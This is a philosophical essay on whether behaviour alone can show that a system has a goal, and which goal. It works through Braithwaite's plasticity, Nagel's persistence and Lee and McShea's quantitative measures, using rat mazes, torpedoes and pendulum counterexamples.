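# Plasticity and persistence as behavioural criteria for attributing goals, and the underdetermination objection

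## What it means to attribute a goal from behaviour

To attribute a goal to something is to claim that it acts for the sake of some outcome. We might say that a salmon swims upstream to reach the stream where it hatched, or that a thermostat switches off the heating to keep a room at twenty degrees. Biologists, psychologists and engineers often make such claims, mostly about things that cannot report their goals. The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite in 1953, Ernest Nagel in 1961 and Charles Taylor in 1964 held, in rather different forms, that such reports are unnecessary because a goal shows in how a system behaves across a range of circumstances. A behaviourist criterion for having a goal is a test that refers only to what a system does in which circumstances, and not to its thoughts, design or history. The main objection to such a test is that behaviour may establish that a system has some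 goal without establishing which one.

Rats in mazes are the stock example, and de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) ran an unusually demanding version in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. Nine rats learned to find one unmarked spot in an open square arena built from a hundred removable sections. A rat that waited at the spot for five seconds could drink chocolate milk. The experimenters then removed sections, leaving gaps that the rats could not cross and that blocked the direct way to the milk. Each rat had ten trials on each of 25 such layouts, with a different starting place for each trial and a limit of 45 seconds. The rats succeeded more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five, and their routes came closer to the shortest one. Some runs were nearly optimal on the first trial in a new layout.

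Someone who watches the rat's successful runs on one layout sees it take different paths to the same place. They may conclude that the rat is trying to get to the milk, and that it went round the gap because the milk was on the other side. They would be drawing this conclusion from behaviour alone, without knowing how the rat's brain works.

*Navigation outside of the box*, a review of navigation research in the laboratory and the field, notes that rats in tunnel mazes can take a shortcut when a known route is blocked, but in most cases only if they have already walked the shortcut while exploring. In a well-known experiment, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish removed the roundabout path that their rats had learned and offered a fan of new ones. According to *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, 19 of 56 rats chose the path that pointed straight at the food, and the result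 has proved hard to reproduce. Rats may therefore be worse at inventing routes than is often thought. This counts against strong claims about rats' mental maps, but it is weaker evidence against attributing goals to them, since a rat that falls back on a familiar second route when the first is closed still gets to the food by more than one route.

### The problem of future causes

Explanation by goals or purposes is called teleology, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts. By the twentieth century, teleology had a poor reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats four complaints that the biologist Ernst Mayr collected: that teleological notions bring in a special life force, that they require causes to work backwards in time, that they conflict with mechanistic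 explanation, and that they attribute minds to things that have none. Other critics add that nobody can test them.

The complaint about backwards causes applies most directly to the rat. A goal understood as a future event comes too late to cause the behaviour, and sometimes it never happens. Suppose the rat turns left ten seconds into a run and drinks half a minute later. If the drinking explains the turn, then a later event caused an earlier one, and as far as anyone knows, causes come before their effects. Now suppose the rat makes the same turn but time runs out before it arrives. An observer would want to explain the turn in the same way, but the rat never drinks, so drinking cannot have caused the turn.

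In *Teleology*, Matthew Tugby answers the worry with cases where the outcome never comes about. A knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. If a teleological explanation can be true when the later event never happens, it is not a claim about what that event did. This seems right, but it leaves open what makes it true that the rat is after the milk, if not the drinking. Whatever does so must hold while the rat is still running. A desire, or some other inner state that represents the milk, would meet this requirement. Nagel objected, as Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, that such an account cannot cover organisms without beliefs or intentions, the subsystems of organisms, or machines. Behaviourists answer that the rat's having the goal shows in the pattern of what it does, or would do, as the circumstances vary.

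### Russell's marks and the paper of 1943

An early catalogue of the pattern came from the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged reprint of a chapter from a book of 1945. Russell gave five marks of goal-directed activity, which hold normally though not without exception:

- Action stops once the organism reaches the goal.
- If the organism has not reached the goal, action usually continues.
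- The action may vary. When one method fails the organism may try another, or make up for a weak method by leaning harder on the rest.
- Organisms reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end is more constant than the means.
- Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

An observer could check most of Russell's examples without holding any view about minds. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If that fails, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. A newt that has lost the lens of an eye grows a new one from the edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. A northern flicker, a bird that commonly lays five to nine eggs, laid 71 in 73 days while someone kept taking eggs from the nest. The most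 telling cases are perhaps those in which something other than the animal's own activity produces the outcome. A beetle on its back stops struggling if someone gives it something to cling to, and a rabbit that has lost blood does not make new red cells if experimenters quickly transfuse the missing amount. In both cases the outcome stops the activity even though the animal didn't produce it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the animal is just running through a fixed routine.

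Russell saw that coming to rest at an end point proves little. A stone rolls downhill until it reaches the bottom, and a physical system may settle into the same equilibrium from several starting points. He thought the stone lacked active persistence, the use of alternative means, and success in the face of difficulties. But his account is not purely behavioural, because he also credited all living activity with some effort or striving, most of it unconscious, and held that the goal somehow helps determine the activity, though nobody knows how. This comes very close to reintroducing a future cause. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, also observes that Russell describes the pattern with words like "goal" and "end", which later theorists in the same tradition thought they could avoid. They had good reason to try, because a definition of having a goal is circular if it mentions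 the goal.

Two years before Russell's book, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow published an account of purpose that did not appeal to striving. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they aimed to define a behaviouristic way of studying natural events, to classify behaviour by it, and to stress the importance of the concept of purpose. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, treats the paper as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

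"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers an object's output, meaning any change the object produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to the input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. It ignores what the object is like inside. It defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and subdivides this because it is so broad. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it and passive if not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this description. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour is not purposeful because there is no final condition towards which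 it moves. The paper reserves "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the object's present distance from the goal corrects its movement.

This gave them a reply to the problem of future causes. They argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and had rejected purpose along with that idea. A torpedo steers by how far off target it is now, so the later impact doesn't have to cause the steering.

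The definition's weakness is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. When someone decides to lift a glass of water and drink, they select that purpose, and their muscles contract in the right order without further choices. This may well be true of people, but it is not an observation of output, so the paper supports its central concept with something its behaviourist method excludes.

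The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this account of purpose in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offered a positive account in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), arguing that goal-directed behaviour occurs because an end requires it.

### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers in this tradition rely mainly on two properties. A system shows plasticity with respect to an outcome when it reaches that outcome from different starting conditions or by different causal routes. It shows persistence when it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances, which are changes that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

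Tugby illustrates both with a falcon. Its behaviour is plastic because it makes its way towards nearby prey wherever in a grassy field it starts, and persistent because it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Roughly, one looks for plasticity by comparing runs and for persistence by interfering with a run under way. The ten starting places in the rat experiment test for plasticity. A direct test of persistence would be to remove a section of floor in front of a rat already heading for the milk. Persistence in this sense requires the system to act differently from how it would have acted without the disturbance. Russell used the word more broadly, to include simply carrying on, as a salmon does when it leaps repeatedly at the same waterfall.

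Neither definition contains the word "goal", or any word for a wish or intention. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that both can also be tested by experiment. An experimenter can place the system in different situations and see whether its behaviour changes in ways that still lead to the supposed outcome. This requires little knowledge of the mechanism inside. Such tests partly answer the complaint that claims about goals are untestable, but they leave open how much plasticity a system needs, and Braithwaite and Nagel both allowed that plasticity comes in degrees.

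A goal in this sense is different from a function. A coat peg has a function but no goal, because it does nothing that could be plastic or persistent. Even when a behaviour has both, they can differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that experiments with artificial light can identify the goal of this movement, which is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. On either view, the experiments can identify what the plankton respond to, but finding out how the response benefits them takes a different kind of inquiry.

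### Three questions in one

The claim that the rat is after the milk answers several questions at once, and the debate often runs them together.

One question is whether the rat has any goal at all, which would distinguish it from a stone rolling downhill. This is the question that plasticity and persistence seem most useful for answering.

An observer can be confident that the rat has a goal without knowing which goal it is. In the experiment, the milk always came at the same spot, so a rat trying to drink milk and a rat trying to reach that spot could have run exactly the same paths.

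The behaviour could be related to the goal in two ways. The pattern might be evidence of something else that constitutes having the goal, such as a state of the rat's brain, or showing the pattern might be all there is to having a goal. Okasha accuses Nagel of confusing these. Mayr had held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program controls it. Nagel objected that we cannot observe the program, so our judgements about which processes have goals, and what the goals are, must rest on something else. Since he thought those judgements reliable, he then looked for a purely behavioural definition. Okasha replies that how we tell whether something is an X is at best a fallible guide to what makes it an X. People could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, but its atomic number is what makes it gold. Mayr could accept everything Nagel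 said about observation and still maintain that the program makes the process goal-directed.

Okasha's criticism defeats that argument, I think it is fair to say, without refuting the behavioural definition itself.

A better argument for behaviourism is that a falcon, a torpedo and a kidney have very little in common internally, so if all three have goals, what they share must be something in their behaviour. Okasha doubts that these things form a real kind. People tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and perhaps they class these things together only because they all seem to be aiming at something.

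Underdetermination is a more serious problem if behaviour defines a goal than if it is only evidence of one. Suppose the milk and the spot fit the rat's behaviour equally well as goals. If behaviour is only evidence, an observer could still try to find out which goal the rat has, perhaps by examining its brain. If having a goal consists only in showing the pattern of behaviour, there is nothing more to find out, so either the rat has no single goal or the definition is incomplete. Okasha, who holds that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, concludes that the definition is at fault and would look for the goal in the system's inner states.

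## Braithwaite's account of plasticity

Okasha blames the behavioural definition. R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, worked out such a definition for plasticity. He presented it to the Aristotelian Society in his presidential address, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and returned to it in chapter 10 of his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

Braithwaite asked whether a future state can explain a present fact. Wesley Salmon reports in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that Braithwaite saw no difficulty in cases of conscious intention, where a desire comes before the action and can explain it. But people also explain behaviour by its goal when conscious intention seems to be missing. Braithwaite's examples included rats in mazes and homing torpedoes, and he needed an account of them that did not rely on desires and beliefs.

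### From initial state to variancy

The account begins with a system and its initial state. For a rat, this is whatever is true of the rat itself at the start of a run, such as how hungry it is and what it has learned. The field conditions are the circumstances outside the rat that affect what it does, including the layout of the walls, the position of the food and where someone puts the rat down. Tugby notes, following the philosopher Justin Garson, that Braithwaite had in mind reaching a goal under different environmental conditions. Summaries of plasticity often speak instead of different "initial positions", which can suggest that only the starting place varies.

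The initial state and the field conditions together determine a causal chain, a series of events in which each brings about the next. The rat smells something, turns left, meets a wall and turns back. Some chains end in the outcome of interest, such as the rat eating the food, and others never get there. Now hold the initial state fixed and let the field conditions vary. The variancy is the set of all the field conditions under which the chain would end in the outcome. Write *s* for the initial state, *f* for one complete set of field conditions, *G* for the outcome, and *c(s, f)* for the chain that *s* and *f* determine. Then:

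*V(s, G)* = the set of every *f* such that *c(s, f)* ends in *G*

The system's behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if *V(s, G)* has more than one member.

*G* can be any outcome. Nobody has to know beforehand that it is a goal, so the definition avoids the circularity that threatened Russell's list of marks. The definition also makes plasticity relative to the initial state. A rat that has just eaten its fill may ignore the food under every condition, and its variancy is then empty, even though the rat and the maze have not changed.

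Salmon uses the terms more loosely, listing plasticity and variancy as two features of goal-directed behaviour. For him, plasticity is having another way to reach the goal when one fails, and variancy is success under a wide variety of conditions. On the stricter reading, variancy is a set, and whether behaviour is plastic depends on how many members the set has. The two readings can classify the same system differently, because a system may succeed under many conditions while having only one way of succeeding.

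The definition assumes that the same initial state and field conditions always produce the same chain. But a rat may reach the food on only eight runs out of ten under what looks like a single condition, either because some small difference went unnoticed or because its behaviour is partly random. The experimenter then has to decide how often the rat must succeed before that condition counts as part of the variancy. Learning also changes the rat's initial state from one run to the next. The rats in the chocolate milk experiment improved with practice on a layout, so each trial tested the variancy of a slightly different state. An experimenter could avoid this by running many similarly trained rats once each, but would then have to assume that the rats are alike.

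### A maze with fifteen conditions

Suppose a maze has five entrances and three inner passages, A, B and C. Before each run the experimenter picks an entrance and closes one of the passages. Everything else stays the same, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 field conditions.

A capable rat reaches the food under twelve of these combinations of entrance and closed passage. It fails only from entrances 3, 4 and 5 when passage C is closed, perhaps because it has never learned another way round. Its variancy has twelve members, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to eating the food. A defective rat always takes the first open passage it comes to, which leads to the food only from entrance 2 with passage A closed. Its variancy has one member, so its behaviour is not plastic. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, combines Braithwaite's plasticity with persistence to define having a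 goal. He likewise thinks that a rat is not directed at feeding if it tends to reach the food from only one entry point and starts scratching its ear in all other cases.

Someone who watched only the runs from entrance 2 with passage A closed could not tell the capable rat from the defective one, because both might take the same turns at the same speed. The rats differ in how they would behave under the other fourteen conditions, so the observer has to watch more runs or find another basis for predicting what the rats would do.

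The runs also need a time limit. A rat that wanders at random will eventually reach the food from any entrance if a route remains open, so with unlimited time its variancy would have all fifteen members. Its variancy with respect to visiting any other corner it could reach would also have fifteen. A limit like the 45 seconds in the chocolate milk experiment would remove most of these lucky successes, at least in a fairly large maze.

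Plasticity comes in degrees because variancies can be larger or smaller. The simplest measure is the number of members, which is twelve for the capable rat and six for a rat that can manage only entrances 1 and 2. But the number depends on how the experimenter divides up the circumstances. If the experimenter also tries each entrance with every passage open, there are twenty conditions, and the capable rat presumably succeeds under seventeen of them, although it is no more capable than before. Its success rate also rises, from 80 to 85 per cent.

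It is safer to compare variancies by checking whether one contains the other. The capable rat succeeds under every condition in which the two-entrance rat succeeds, and under others too, so it is more plastic however one counts the conditions. This method cannot rank every pair. For example, it cannot rank the capable rat against one that succeeds from all five entrances but only when passage C is closed.

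If a straight corridor ran from entrance 1 to the food and passed none of A, B and C, a rat that could only walk straight ahead would reach the food from entrance 1 whichever passage was closed. Its variancy would have three members, so by the definition its behaviour would be plastic, even though it did the same thing every time. This is hard to accept, and it isn't what Salmon describes, since this rat has no second method to fall back on.

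### Two ways of knowing a variancy

An observer can rarely try every condition. Braithwaite recognised two ways of finding out what a variancy contains without doing so.

One way to find the variancy is to deduce it from causal laws. An engineer who knows how a torpedo's sensors, rudder and motor work can calculate its path from the target's speed and course and the state of the sea. Repeating the calculation for other conditions gives the variancy, which might include every ship within a certain range that is slower than the torpedo, but no faster ones. The engineer can then say that the torpedo turned to port in order to hit the ship. But this adds no new prediction, because the engineer included each condition in the variancy only after calculating that the torpedo would hit its target under it. According to Salmon, Braithwaite regarded the explanation by a goal in such a case as shorthand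 for a much more complicated causal explanation, and as philosophically not very interesting.

The other way is induction from past success. Suppose nobody knows enough about rats' brains to calculate a route, but an experimenter has watched the capable rat succeed under nine varied conditions. The experimenter infers that it would also succeed from entrance 2 with passage B closed, a condition it has never faced. This inference doesn't follow from any causal law the experimenter knows, and it could be false, so here attributing a goal does let the experimenter predict something new. The prediction is also unusual because it specifies how the run will end but not the route. The experimenter may have no idea whether the rat will go through A or C and still be fairly sure that it will be eating within 45 seconds.

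Past successes support the prediction more strongly when they are varied, so nine successes from different entrances with different closures are better evidence than nine repetitions of one run. The experimenter can still be wrong, because the same reasoning would suggest that the capable rat can manage entrance 5 with passage C closed, when in fact it cannot. This is the ordinary risk of induction, and testing the rat in that condition would expose the mistake. The method is less helpful for a system that has never succeeded, a difficulty that Israel Scheffler raised against Braithwaite, as Tugby recounts.

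The value of explaining behaviour by a goal therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. If physiologists could one day calculate a rat's path from the state of its brain and the layout of the maze, they could deduce its variancy. "It turned left to get to the food" would then be as dispensable as the same kind of remark about the torpedo, although nothing about the rat would have changed. Braithwaite perhaps slightly undervalued goal explanations that serve only as shorthand. A ship's captain who has no time to solve the engineer's equations can still predict a good deal from knowing only that a torpedo is a homing one.

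### In what sense the account is reductive

Braithwaite defines plasticity using only states, circumstances, causal chains and outcomes, without mentioning goals, purposes or intentions. If having a goal consists in this kind of plasticity, perhaps with persistence added, then to say that the rat's goal is the food is only to say how its runs would end under various conditions. Each run has ordinary causes, none of which are future events, and the eating enters the account only as the point where many possible causal chains end.

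Tugby points out that theories of this family also treat having a goal as a present property of the system. How natural selection or a designer produced the system does not determine its goal, and a system that came together by accident could have a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in their 1950 reply to Richard Taylor that a weapon could be set up to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended.

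Braithwaite's account does not imply that anyone can yet replace talk of a rat's goals with a full causal explanation. Salmon reports that Braithwaite thought a teleological explanation legitimate and interesting in just those cases where a complete physical and chemical explanation may be unavailable, though there was no reason to think such an explanation impossible in principle. Nagel went further, arguing that causal explanations of many physiological processes are already available and could replace the teleological ones.

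Braithwaite's definition also doesn't imply that the rat's parts account for its plasticity. Kodaj uses this to define "spooky teleology", the purposes in nature that modern science is supposed to have abolished. He defines it as a plastic and persistent disposition that does not reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of anything outside it. Most physicalists will deny that any such disposition exists. But they could agree with a believer about every member of a rat's variancy and disagree only about whether the rat's cells and molecules explain it. So Braithwaite's definition reduces claims about goals to claims about causal chains, and it takes a separate argument to show that physics and chemistry account for the chains.

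### Woodfield's fan

The count of fifteen conditions came from ignoring nearly everything about the maze except entrances and closed passages. Andrew Woodfield based an objection on this kind of choice in 1976. He argued that one can turn a single causal chain into many that converge on one outcome by describing its start more finely than its end.

Kodaj illustrates the objection with a rat that reaches the food from one initial state and wanders aimlessly in hundreds of other cases. The rat will also reach the food from a state that differs from the successful one by a single molecule, which makes two favourable states, and a change to some other molecule gives a third. The same reasoning applies to the defective rat in the maze of fifteen conditions. It succeeds only from entrance 2 with passage A closed, but this one condition covers an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules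 in the air. If an observer lists each arrangement separately, the rat's variancy has an enormous number of members. The middle of the chain divides just as easily, since a paw that lands slightly further left makes a different path, but the end is still the single outcome of eating the food.

A change of description alone therefore makes the rat highly plastic. The same change makes a stone that falls off a shelf plastic, and if everything is plastic, plasticity cannot help to pick out the things that have goals. Comparisons are less affected by this problem than the bare requirement of more than one member, because the capable rat still succeeds from places where the defective rat gets lost, however finely an observer divides up the conditions. But such a comparison does not establish whether the defective rat is plastic at all.

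Kodaj replies that redescribing the start doesn't make the rat's behaviour plastic, just as calling tails "legs" doesn't give dogs five legs. He says one must describe the final state and the activity leading up to it at the same level of detail, because they belong to the same level of reality. This requirement does remove the apparent plasticity in his example. If the observer specifies the start down to the last molecule, the end must be specified that way too. The runs then no longer share an end, because each finishes with its own arrangement of molecules in the rat, the food and the air. If the observer describes the end as the rat eating, the start should be something like the rat being at entrance 2, and the variancy goes back to one member.

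At the molecular level, however, the capable rat is not plastic either, because its twelve successful runs end in twelve different arrangements of molecules. It is plastic only if the description is coarse enough for different runs to count as ending in the same way, and a rule that the start and the end must match does not determine how coarse that is. Kodaj could fairly answer that an interest in what rats are after already sets the level of description at rats, passages and food. This rules out molecules, but it does not obviously rule out smaller refinements. Suppose the observer divides each entrance into a left half and a right half. Both halves are places where a rat can stand, much like the place where it eats. The defective rat now succeeds under two conditions, which is enough to make it plastic by Braithwaite's definition.

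An observer can also get the same effect by making the end broader. If a rat falls asleep as soon as someone puts it down, its variancy for being somewhere in the maze when time runs out has all fifteen members, three more than the capable rat's variancy for food. Being in the maze and being at entrance 2 are both facts about where a rat is, so it is hard to see any mismatch of level between them. Kodaj can still deny that this outcome is the sleeping rat's goal, since his definition also requires persistence and a sleeping rat does nothing to correct its course. But in that case the persistence requirement excludes the rat, and the rule about levels of detail plays no part.

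The reason he gives for the rule is also open to some doubt. He calls it completely unmotivated to describe the start and the end at different levels, but physicists do this when they explain why a gas spreads evenly through a box. They describe the start in terms of molecules and the end in terms of the gas as a whole, and show that almost all the possible starting arrangements lead to the same result. This is informative, but it gives us no reason to think that the gas has a goal.

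The reply therefore answers the molecule example without giving plasticity a general defence. I think the troublesome cases all include extra conditions that make no difference to what the system has to do. A better rule would count two field conditions separately only if the movements that lead to the outcome under one would fail under the other. If someone moves a single molecule of air, the defective rat can still reach the food by repeating its earlier run exactly, so its variancy does not grow. The sleeping rat's fifteen conditions count as one, since lying still works in all of them, and so do the three conditions of the rat that only walks straight ahead. The capable rat keeps much of its score, because a run that works from one entrance would usually take it into a wall from another, and a run through passage A fails when A is closed.

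This rule mentions only movements, circumstances and outcomes, so Braithwaite could have accepted it while keeping his account reductive. It also fits Kodaj's introduction of plasticity, which says that moderate changes to the initial state should make virtually no difference to the final state. A change of one molecule is too small to count as moderate. The rule makes "moderate" more definite by counting a change as large enough to matter when the old movements would no longer work.

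The rule does not give an exact count of conditions. A rat that starts a centimetre further left may still reach the food with the same movements. The same may be true of the next centimetre, but after ten such steps those movements would take it into a wall. There is no precise point at which one condition becomes two, so many claims about how plastic a system is will have to stay rough. The rule also does not exclude a simpler kind of counterexample, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from whichever side it is released. The ball has to roll right when released on the left and left when released on the right, so these count as different conditions and the ball qualifies as plastic.

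## Persistence, and the problem of the ball in the bowl

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from every side is plastic even on a strict count of conditions. This suggests that a system with a goal must do more than reach the same end from many starting points. Ernest Nagel held that it must also be persistent, meaning that it copes with things that go wrong on the way.

### What persistence requires

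To be persistent, a system must compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. Tugby's definition requires this only within a certain range, and the disturbances may come from inside or outside the system. A breeze that ruffles a falcon's feathers but would not spoil the hunt is not a disturbance in this sense. A falcon can be persistent even on a hunt where nothing goes wrong, because the definition concerns what it would do if something did.

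Mayr had proposed that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it, and Nagel relied on persistence to argue that this is not enough. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but if someone holds the shin down, the reflex includes no other movement that would raise the foot.

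An animal can be highly plastic without being persistent, or the reverse. One rat might look over the maze from its entrance, pick an open route and then run it with its eyes shut. If it reaches the food under all fifteen conditions, it is highly plastic. But it isn't persistent, because if someone closes a passage during the run, it runs into the barrier and stays there. Another rat might set out only from entrance 2 and freeze anywhere else, but once moving, get around whatever the experimenter puts in front of it. This rat is highly persistent but hardly plastic with respect to starting places.

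Plasticity and persistence are not wholly separate, however. A closure in mid-run is one more circumstance outside the rat, so each closure the rat gets round adds a member to its variancy in Braithwaite's account of plasticity. Persistence against outside disturbances therefore always involves some plasticity, though the rat with its eyes shut shows that plasticity can occur without persistence.

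### Nagel's analysis

Nagel set out his analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. He describes a system *S* and a state *G* that *S* is in or could be in. He then picks out the parts of *S* (*A*, *B* and *C*) whose condition causally affects whether *S* is in *G*. Each part has a state variable, a feature that can change, such as its temperature or the rate at which it works. The values of all the variables at one time give the overall state of *S*.

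Suppose these values put *S* in *G*. As Tugby reconstructs the account, *S* is "directively organised" towards *G*, which is Nagel's term for having *G* as a goal, if it would behave as follows:

1. One variable, say that of *A*, changes by an amount that would take *S* out of *G* if *B* and *C* stayed as they were. Nagel calls this a primary variation.
2. *B*, *C* or both change in response.
3. At some later time the new values together put *S* in *G*, or at least *S* is moving back towards *G*.

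One of Nagel's examples was the water in mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, retells a simplified version in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Some invented figures show how the steps apply. On a cool day an animal's blood gains 100 millilitres of water an hour from the gut and 20 from the muscles. It loses 80 through the kidneys and 40 through sweat, so gains and losses balance at 120. The day then turns hot and the loss through sweat rises to 100. This is a primary variation, because if nothing else changed, the blood would lose 60 millilitres an hour more than it gained and would soon fall well below 90 per cent. But the loss through the kidneys falls to 40 and the gain from the muscles rises to 40, so gains and losses balance again at 140.

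The organs respond only after the blood has lost some water, so the muscles must briefly release a little more than this. The analysis allows for such delays because it depends on where the system is at some later time. Bedau notes that followers of this approach also count a system as goal-directed if it only hovers around the goal state or gradually approaches it.

When an animal drinks water, the change comes from outside it, and Nagel handles such cases by adding a variable for the environment. No animal can compensate for every change, and one that goes without water in the heat for long enough will die. The wider the range of primary variations a system can compensate for, the more directively organised Nagel took it to be. As with variancies, this comparison is safest when one range contains the other.

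Nagel's analysis leaves open how *B* and *C* come to respond, but it does mention the parts of the system. Applying the analysis to blood requires knowing about kidneys and muscles, or at least being able to measure what each contributes. So it is not a strictly behaviourist criterion, although persistence as Tugby defines it can be part of one.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both properties into numbers. They did not aim to say which systems have goals, but to compare systems that people already agree to be goal-directed. The measures do not depend on McShea's own theory that an external field directs such systems. Persistence, in their sense, is how much more often something moves towards the goal than it would by chance:

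*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the probability that a random move would be towards the goal. Suppose a rat in a long corridor makes 100 moves, 70 of them towards the food. It can only go forwards or back, so *R* is 0.5, and *P* = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A rat moving at random would score about 0, and one that never moved away from the food would score 1. The correction for chance matters near walls. If a wall makes 60 per cent of random moves lead towards the food, the same 70 moves give only (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

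Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is now the slope of a line relating path length to starting distance. If a rat that starts 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the food typically walks 20, 40 and 60 centimetres to reach it, the slope is 2 and *Q* is 0.5. A rat that always went straight to the food would have a slope and a *Q* of 1.

Neither measure quite matches the definition behind it. *P* does not compare what a system does after a disturbance with what it would have done without one. Lee and McShea say that the nature of the disturbance does not matter, so persistence amounts to a tendency to move towards the goal from wherever the system is. *Q* measures how direct the paths are, and hardly reflects how many different conditions the system can start from. Lee and McShea chose *Q* to deal with the problem that the randomly wandering rat raised for variancies. A time limit solves the same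 problem more crudely.

They first applied the measures to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily up the channel. An *E. coli* swims straight, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction, but its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. The researchers divided the channel into bands and checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the channel. In most bands persistence was about 0.04. In one of them, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were up the channel, which is 52.3 per cent and gives a *P* of 0.045. To measure plasticity, they drew a finishing line across the channel at an arbitrary place and got a *Q* of 0.714. A line further up the channel gave 0.502.

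Their other subject was a person who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. The person made 40 searches, each starting from the centre. At distances of up to twelve grid units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and was clearly higher within about four units of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Each extra unit of starting distance added 5.673 steps to the typical path, so *Q* was 0.176.

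Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria scored low on one and high on the other while the person did the reverse. They warn against comparing such different set-ups, and the scores don't show that bacteria pursue their goals more efficiently than people do. The evidence for independence is also weaker than it looks, because only bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera could follow them counted towards *Q*. Bacteria that wandered were more likely to be excluded, so the ones that remained probably took straighter paths than the rest would have. Lee and McShea acknowledge that few paths qualified, but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope.

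A thought experiment in the same paper makes the case better. One person always has the goal in mind but approaches it in inefficient zigzags, while another mostly dithers and occasionally makes great progress. Suppose the first takes 100 steps of a centimetre, of which 90 bring them a millimetre closer and 10 take them a millimetre further away. They cover 100 centimetres to get 8 centimetres closer, so *P* is 0.8 and, if the same pattern holds at other distances, *Q* is 0.08. The other person makes 98 shuffles of a millimetre, half of them in the wrong direction, and two strides of 40 centimetres straight towards the goal. Their *P* is 0.02 and their *Q* is about 0.89. Part of this contrast arises because a shuffle and a stride each count as one move in *P*.

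### The ball and the pendulum

These measures do not exclude the ball in the bowl. Suppose someone releases it from rest on the side of the bowl and ends the run when it first reaches the bottom, just as the search for the heat source ended when the person found it. Every move is towards the bottom, so *P* is 1. The path is exactly as long as the starting distance, so *Q* is also 1. These are the maximum scores, far above those of the person with a finger on the plate. Lee and McShea can accept this because they deny that any score is enough to make a system goal-directed.

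The ball also seems to satisfy the definitions. If someone pushes it up the side, it would stay out of place unless something brought it back, and gravity and the slope of the bowl do so. After a gust of wind sets a pendulum swinging, it returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings. Nagel conceded, in words that Bedau quotes, that persistence and plasticity apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". A cup of tea cooling to room temperature would be another example. Nagel thought that if all of these had goals, the concept would no longer distinguish anything and we could do without it.

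### Independent variables

To exclude such cases, Nagel required the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam reaching the cylinders and slows the engine. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature connects the two. For the ball, by contrast, the laws of motion seem to fix the returning force for any given height up the side of the bowl.

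Bedau tests several versions of this requirement and finds that none works. Having two independent variables isn't enough. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band, its length changes with the temperature, which is independent of gravity, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring two independent restoring forces would exclude this pendulum, but not one with a steel bob above a magnet, which both gravity and magnetism pull back. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the blood fails the test, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to one another.

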